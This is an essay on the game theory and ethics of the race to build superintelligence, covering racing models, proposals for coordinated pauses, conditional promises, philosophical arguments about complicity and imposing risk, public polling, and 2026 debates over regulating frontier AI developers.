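A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts a number on the point at which the game changes. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the cost of a catastrophe, *p* the chance that a new superintelligence causes one, and zero the value of nobody building. Building alone is then worth

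(1 − *p*)·*W* − *p*·*D*,

which is negative when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that level of risk, a country would rather hold back if its rival does. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because there is no race to lose if the rival is certain to hold back. But fear of losing, the usual reason for racing, does affect how much a country needs to trust its rival to hold back. Take an invented case in which the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, losing is as bad as winning is good, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. A country should then build if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to build. If losing is three times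 as bad, that figure falls to 38%. This calculation, which is not in the post, suggests why countries that agree about the danger may still race.

Leaders may also value victory more than their citizens do. A commenter on the post suggested, for example, that they may hope it will save them from dying of old age. Leaders who value victory more have a larger *W*, and so a higher threshold.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI and that each chooses whether to hurry at the expense of safety. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to hurry. If the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still hurry. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*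 (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. The race can end only if each country believes that it is dangerous and that the other sees the danger and will act on it.

### How a race wears down safety

A race can also make each project more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between *n* teams. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

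A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A team with no hostility (*e* = 0) doesn't mind who succeeds, and a fully hostile team (*e* = 1) considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s·e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

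*s* = *μ*/(*e·n*).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*e·n*), or zero if *μ* is at least *e·n*. With full hostility and *μ* = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know every team's. The next table shows the results of all three formulas for *μ* = 2, where the gap between the most and least skilled possible teams counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

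| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | Full | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | Half | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | Full | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them generally raise the risk. But if teams know only their own skill and skill matters enough, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak team that has cut corners is less likely to win. Surprisingly, more information about skill also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When everyone's skill is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second-place team, so it takes few precautions if its lead is narrow. Its safety equals its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

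This complicates the case for openness about AI progress. Publishing how capable each company's AI systems are could intensify a race, even if it also warns the public. Evidence that rivals are keeping their safety promises should ease the race, but the model doesn't include such promises.

Teams in the model also can't stay out of the race, so it can show how racing erodes safety but not whether anyone should enter. And it assumes that a disaster is no worse than a hated rival's success. Few people would say that about extinction, and if disaster were worse in the model, teams would have more reason to be careful.

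### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and pausing, where disaster can be far worse than defeat. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while pausing carries none. The outcome depends mostly on *C*, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

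Applying their formulas to a few cases gives the values of *C* above which a country would pause.

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, winner's advantage 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, winner takes all, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 73% chance of winning, winner takes all | 0.4 | 4.3 |
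| The leader's rival | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first case, both countries race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each would pause even if it didn't trust the other. Sharing the benefits of AI makes a pause easier to agree on because it reduces what a country gains by cheating. Uncertainty about the technology also helps, because it makes racing less likely to decide who wins.

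The trailing country is harder to persuade than the leader, because it would probably lose a contest in which both were careful. If the gap is large enough, there is a range of conditions in the model under which the leader pauses for its own safety and the other country races to overtake it. An American offer to pause while ahead might therefore look to China like a way to make the American lead permanent, unless it came with a share of the benefits.

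However, Roussel and colleagues use "pause" to mean something much milder than a halt. A country that pauses can still win, and if both countries pause, one of them eventually gets a safe superintelligence. Under a lasting ban neither country gets one, so each is more tempted to cheat. By the formula in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a country facing a 15% risk of catastrophe, whose rival had already stopped, would stop too only if catastrophe were at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Anyone who counts extinction as a catastrophe might readily accept that ratio, but a government that doubts the danger might not.

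Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger. They cite the open letters of 2023, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity, the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed, and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded. Most of this evidence is a few years old, and a government sacrifices much less by signing a declaration than by giving up a lead in AI.

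### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that, although the race is dangerous, a large lead is the way to survive it. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss. He argued that the United States could use part of a "healthy lead" to work on safety when the danger was greatest, and then oversee the building of an international safety regime from a position of strength. If an authoritarian government built superintelligence first, it might be able to stay in power permanently.

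The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this, since the leader's safety rises with its lead. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI. It says that export controls on chips and American and allied innovation have given democracies a "substantial lead" in computing power.

But a country can widen its lead either by going faster or by slowing its rival, and only going faster leaves it less time for safety. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, a country that develops AI twice as fast has half as long to study the systems at each level of ability. Export controls slow a rival without reducing this time, but they may increase hostility, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a more hostile leader takes fewer precautions for the same lead.

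Rendall and colleagues object that a race could end in disaster for the country that starts it in three ways: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States gain a decisive advantage. In the past, countries that feared a rival would gain such an advantage have sometimes attacked first. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so a government might also bomb a nuclear power's data centres, even though that would be extraordinarily reckless. Governments also can't count AI systems as they count missiles, so each side might enter a war overestimating its chances.

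The plan also needs a government that wants to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance". They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

These objections are strongest if China isn't racing yet. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that it is, and they note that the US government has loosened its chip controls, allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 to China. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. This is one company's plan rather than a national programme, but American companies are also pursuing superintelligence without a national programme.

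Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing because a country influences whether its rival races, so treating the race as inevitable may help to start it. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. Supporters of racing could reply that China is such a rival, but they would have to show that restraint would make no difference to its choice.

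### Slowing down together in late 2026

The people closest to the technology have begun asking for a way to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access that employees have.
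2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic took the first step alone. The others need cooperation, though Amodei does not insist on taking them in order.

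In November, Amodei outlined a US law based on five principles. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to testing by the government or licensed organisations, and host embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, and the law would also regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. The government could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

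Such a law would do much to solve the assurance problem among American companies, since each would know that the others had to follow the same rules. It would not bind China, so how much time it could gain depends partly on the American lead.

That lead is "nowhere near" as long as the many years of slowdown that Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks necessary. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety without giving up the lead. The two positions are compatible for a short slowdown, but the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could use up a lead of several months unless China slowed down too. A lead in computing power might last longer than a lead in models, since distillation doesn't give rivals better chips.

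#### Amodei's condition

On 6 December, Amodei said the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but added "we should try". Betz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the freeze would also have to be verifiable.

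Six days earlier, he had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In his new statement he is still pessimistic about feasibility, but he treats a pause that includes China as worth seeking. Someone in an assurance game would rank the options the same way. Including China also removes one of his main reasons for opposing a halt, the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first.

Amodei considers a global slowdown more realistic. According to AsiaOne, he expects democracies to constrain China with export controls and better security, while China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. In this account, neither side would need to trust the other much. But export controls could convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to win rather than to make AI safe.

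China has shown some interest in the problem. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping gave a speech mentioning the risk of losing control of AI. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not commit either country to slow down.

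#### The accord and the Paris Call

The agreements that companies and governments have signed are weaker than what Amodei proposes. The White House accord supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators but sets no limit on speed. In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

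These agreements may still help companies get used to inspecting and warning one another. They do little for a developer that wants to stop but fears being the only one, because a rival could keep every promise in them and develop AI as fast as before.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies is too narrow for dangers on the scale Amodei describes. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Wider membership might make an agreement more legitimate, and countries without frontier developers have less to gain from cheating. But the United States and China would still have to accept the restrictions.

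#### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project would reverse Amodei's order. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. They would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

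In the two-developer example, pausing first might be worthwhile even if the rival is unlikely to follow. Suppose the rival will certainly build if the developer does, but might stop if the developer stops first. If the rival stops, the risk falls to 5%. If it doesn't, the developer resumes, having lost some ground, and faces a risk of 28% instead of 27%. Pausing first is therefore worthwhile if the rival has a better than 4% chance of following. A developer that stopped for good would face a 30% risk if its rival continued, so it would need a 12% chance of the rival following.

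The result depends on how much a failed pause raises the risk and how much a successful one lowers it. If a failed pause raised the risk to 32%, the rival would need about a 19% chance of following for the pause to break even. If a failed pause raised the risk by only one point, but an agreement lowered it only to 20%, the rival would need a 12.5% chance. Amodei could argue that the United States would lose a great deal by pausing, because its lead is short. Lifland could answer that a brief pause wouldn't use up the whole lead, and that China is more likely to negotiate with a country that has already stopped. The relevant chance is that China would join *after* an American pause, so calling its chances of joining "very low" doesn't settle the matter.

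### "We stop if others do"

A developer afraid to stop first can promise to stop if its rivals do. If both developers in the example make and keep this promise, the risk is 5%. If one refuses and builds, the other builds too and the risk is 27%. The developer that made the promise never faces the 30% risk that comes with being the only one to stop. It also does at least as well as it would by building unconditionally, whatever its rival chooses.

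Such promises can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, two countries that keep their promises get 3 each. A country that refuses to promise gets 2, because its rival races too. But each country would do still better by secretly breaking its promise, so the promises need outside support. In an assurance game, a country that trusts the other has no reason to cheat.

Two developers that each promise to stop *after* the other has stopped will both keep building. They need a common date for stopping, or an agreement that takes effect once enough developers have signed. They also have to settle which rivals count and what counts as stopping. If "others" means every developer in the world, a single small company can release everyone from the promise by continuing to build. If each developer judges for itself whether the condition holds, it can always find a reason to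 continue.

A rival must also believe the promise will be kept. Inspections help if they reveal cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead. *Against racing to AGI* treats enforcement as a separate requirement, because inspections show whether a country has complied but don't penalize cheating. Severe economic sanctions are one possible penalty, though there are few detailed proposals.

Another is deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang have proposed that rival powers threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks first and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but doubt it would last. As data centres became harder to sabotage by other means, the threat would come to depend on missiles, and a mistaken belief about what a rival was training could start a war. Better algorithms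 would also let developers do without the large data centres that make good targets.

A developer can make its promise more believable by making a sacrifice it would avoid if it were bluffing. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run is a modest example, and an American pause would be a much larger one. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research as a signal that requires less sacrifice. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to launch one by accident. Likewise, no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But methods that also make AI more useful would be riskier to share.

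Who makes the promise also matters. A company can't commit its competitors or its government, and it can change its own policy later, as Anthropic did with its original commitment to pause. Amodei can say that the American industry should stop if China does, but only the US government could offer the Chinese government that exchange. A law requiring American companies to stop once China verifiably stopped would be a much stronger commitment, especially if inspectors were ready to start work in both countries.

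## Whether a favourable comparison makes building permissible

A favourable comparison of risks doesn't settle whether a developer may build a system that could kill people who would otherwise have survived. In the invented example, building lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 27.5% to 25.5%. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, building saves a net 160 million lives on average. But the 25.5% includes a 4.5% chance that the developer's own system causes the catastrophe (a 30% chance of deciding the outcome times a 15% risk). That system therefore kills 360 million people on average, some of whom would have survived if the developer had stayed out.

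### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better to drop the research, but he defends himself like this:

1. If I refuse the job, somebody equally able will take it.
2. So the outcome will be the same whether I take it or not.
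3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to take the job.

The same reasoning would excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since someone else will always take the work. Glover still finds this reasoning hard to refute because, as a consequentialist, he judges acts by their results and so accepts the third step.

Glover attacks the second step instead. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can look for more useful work, which the other applicants might not have bothered to do. His refusal may make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he must live with years of deceit. Small influences can also reinforce themselves in what Glover calls spirals, as when a few people sell a currency, confidence falls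 and more people sell. Glover concedes that these effects don't always decide the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

An engineer with an offer from an AI company is in much the same position as Glover's scientist. The company will probably fill the post anyway, but she should ask what she could do elsewhere, perhaps at a government testing institute, and whether her joining will encourage others to join. The excuse that the work will happen anyway is weaker for a founder, because a new AI company may not exist unless its founders start it, whereas Glover's laboratory exists whatever the scientist decides.

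A consequentialist must also compare building with campaigning for a halt, and choose whichever lowers the risk more.

Glover also rejects the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers' bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Likewise, if a thousand employees together make a dangerous system possible, each shares responsibility for the danger, however minor their job.

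### George and the keener rival

AI companies usually claim that if they don't build advanced AI, somebody worse will. Bernard Williams describes a case of this kind in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously.

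Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the most happiness overall, tells George to accept. His family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, for these reasons:

1. Utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.
2. George's duty therefore depends on other people's plans. He must work on weapons because somebody else is eager to.
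3. His opposition to such weapons, which may be central to his life, counts as one satisfaction among many, and he must give it up if the sum goes against it.
4. This cuts him off from the convictions that make his actions his own, and so it is "an attack on his integrity".

Glover replies that other people may suffer because George refuses to do what he feels is wrong. He thinks strong moral feelings can be mistaken, and that a person who overrides them after reflection hasn't lost his integrity. We can admire somebody who can't bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think he should have done it.

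Williams's objection applies to some people in the AI industry more than others. Amodei writes that he moved from biology to AI because he thought AI would be the best way to find treatments for disease, so he is following his convictions by building it. The objection is more serious for a safety researcher who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but joins a company to keep a careless person out of the job.

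George also has an advantage over a frontier developer, because he can do good simply by working with less zeal than his rival. A company that wants to influence the industry by staying at the frontier has to develop AI about as fast as its competitors. If George could keep his job only by producing weapons faster than the zealous man, he would have little reason to take it.

### What developers do together

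In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) includes considering only the effects of a single act among his "mistakes in moral mathematics". If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot alone changes whether he dies. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither person acted wrongly. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On this view, a developer can't excuse its part in a race by pointing out that the others would have raced anyway.

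Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he writes that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough, as long as we ask what each person could have expected. If the two killers agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because this made the other's shot more likely. Likewise, a developer whose entry draws rivals into a race can't treat their racing as something it had no part in.

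Parfit distinguishes two ways in which a group can fail to avoid a bad outcome. In the first, nobody can improve matters alone, but trying does no harm, so a consequentialist should try if there is "the slightest chance" that enough others will too. In the second, a person who tries alone makes things worse, so the right choice depends on what the others will probably do. The two distrustful developers in the earlier example are in the second position, since the risk is 27% if both build and 30% if only one holds back. Each can be right to build, given what it expects of the other, but together they do wrong, because the risk would be 5% if both held back.

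Another mistake is to ignore tiny chances when very many lives are at stake. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million. If each of many components carried that risk every day, they would soon have a disaster. If one engineer's work at an AI company raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it causes 8,000 deaths on average. A safety researcher who lowers the chance by the same amount saves 8,000 lives on average, so this arithmetic can support joining a company as well as refusing to.

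### Putting other people at risk

In a second example, Williams describes Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. The captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim kills one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, though he finds this less obvious than utilitarians do. An important difference from AI development is that the captives are begging Jim to accept, while most of the people an AI developer puts at risk have never been asked.

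Philosophers disagree about when it is permissible to put people at risk without their consent. One position is that imposing a risk is acceptable if, judged beforehand, it improves each person's prospects. Johann Frick defends a version of this in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). On this view, a vaccine that will kill a few people can be justified to everyone if it gives each of them a better chance of survival.

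A developer with a 15% risk passes this test if the alternative is abstention, because building lowers everybody's risk by two percentage points. If the alternative is a halt that holds, building raises everybody's risk from 5% to 25.5%, and the developer would have to show that the benefits of AI to each person outweigh the added risk. People also have only the developer's word that its own risk is 15%, and a risk of 22% would be enough to make building riskier than abstaining.

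David McCarthy argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) that people have a right not to be put at risk. Such a right can't cover every risk, or it would forbid driving. But Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that an industry should not normally expose members of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. A 15% risk is 1,500 times as high, and even the 4.5% chance that the developer's system kills everyone is 450 times as high.

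Most people who believe in rights think that rights can give way when respecting them would be disastrous. If rivals carried a 95% risk, the same careful project would lower the total risk from 86% to 71% and might be justified as an emergency measure. An emergency exception is much harder to claim for a reduction of two percentage points, especially when the developer decides for itself that there is an emergency.

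In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson sets out a third position, based on fairness. He thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from having roads. AI developers share the danger they create, since a catastrophe would kill them too, but they also get salaries, stock and influence that most people don't.

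A developer could make the exchange fairer by sharing the gains. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists some of Anthropic's ideas for this, including wage insurance and a larger social safety net. Such measures would mostly help people in countries that adopt them, while a catastrophe would affect everyone. They also wouldn't help anyone killed by a failed launch, so a fair system would probably have to give people a say before the launch.

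### The old, the sick and the young

People also have different interests in when superintelligence arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that death is much closer for the elderly and gravely ill than for most people. It finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

The following calculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, shows how far people's interests can diverge. It assumes that launching now carries a 15% risk, that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and that a successful launch saves everyone still alive.

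| Person | Yearly chance of dying | Chance of surviving if launch is now | Chance of surviving if launch is in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 85% | 91% |
| Person of about 80 | 5% | 85% | 71% |
| Gravely ill person | 30% | 85% | 15% |

A one-year delay helps anyone whose yearly chance of dying is below about 1.7%, which in rich countries means most people under 70. A large majority would therefore gain by waiting, but each of them would gain much less than a gravely ill person would lose. In the table, the ill person's loss from a five-year delay is as large as the combined gains of 12 healthy 20-year-olds.

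Supporters of building can fairly say that a halt also imposes deaths without consent, because a government that banned superintelligence would be deciding for dying patients who might prefer to take the gamble. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery fits such patients, but a patient normally consents only to her own operation, and no hospital would perform one that might kill everybody in the building, even if the patient wanted it.

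In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick or their families whether they want to endanger the families for a possible cure. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower than Yudkowsky and Soares do can still accept this point.

A failed launch kills healthy people, while a halt leaves the sick without a treatment that doesn't yet exist. These deaths differ morally if killing is worse than failing to save. Glover doubts that this distinction matters much, and many consequentialists agree. Either way, no option has everybody's consent, so somebody has to decide on behalf of people who disagree.

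### What people say they want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The requirement for public buy-in is a demand for consent, since without it the ban would stay in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely.

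The institute also polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute isn't neutral, and the 64% includes both people who would wait and people who would never build it. The wording also leaves out any downside of waiting.

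In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But data security is a much more familiar concern than extinction, so some of the 80% may have been thinking mainly of their privacy.

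These polls are good evidence that most Americans don't want a race. They are weaker evidence about whether a careful company should build, because neither poll asked what such a company should do if its rivals won't stop. Someone could want a worldwide ban and still hope that, without one, the most careful company stays in business. The polls also covered only Americans, and both are more than a year old.

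### Who should decide

Karpf, who doesn't want the AI industry to police itself, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Amodei compares the outside evaluators working at Anthropic to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines.

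Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them as much as Anthropic's staff earn, they aren't independent, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He wants the government to enforce the rules and hold companies liable for the harm they do.

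David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is equally suspicious of Anthropic but wants less regulation. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competition. In October he had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier system. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

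Congress could answer this complaint by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper. But algorithms are improving too, so a higher threshold might exempt dangerous models along with harmless start-ups.

Sacks would leave safety to the developers, and told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Constantin reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline the companies (*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent accidents they can afford to pay for, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe, which would bankrupt the company and might leave nobody to sue it.

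Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson has taken a similar position. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that he opposed a moratorium in September and said the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. So Amodei was asking the government for rules while two of the people best placed to provide them were leaving the decision to companies like his.

Amodei has asked for increasingly strong outside powers over AI developers. Axios reported that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator can't block a release.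 In November Amodei proposed that the government's power should also cover training. This matters because a power over releases doesn't address a system that is dangerous before it is released.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that these proposals have met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture has some force against rules that Anthropic already follows and its competitors don't, but less against a power to block training, which the government would probably use first on the most advanced models, including Anthropic's. Whether that power would be a real check depends on details such as who appoints the officials, who pays the testers and whether the company can overrule them.

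A government may also want powerful AI for its own purposes, so it isn't a neutral judge either. An American agency would answer to only about 4% of the people at risk. It could stop an American company from endangering people in other countries, but it couldn't consent to the danger on their behalf.
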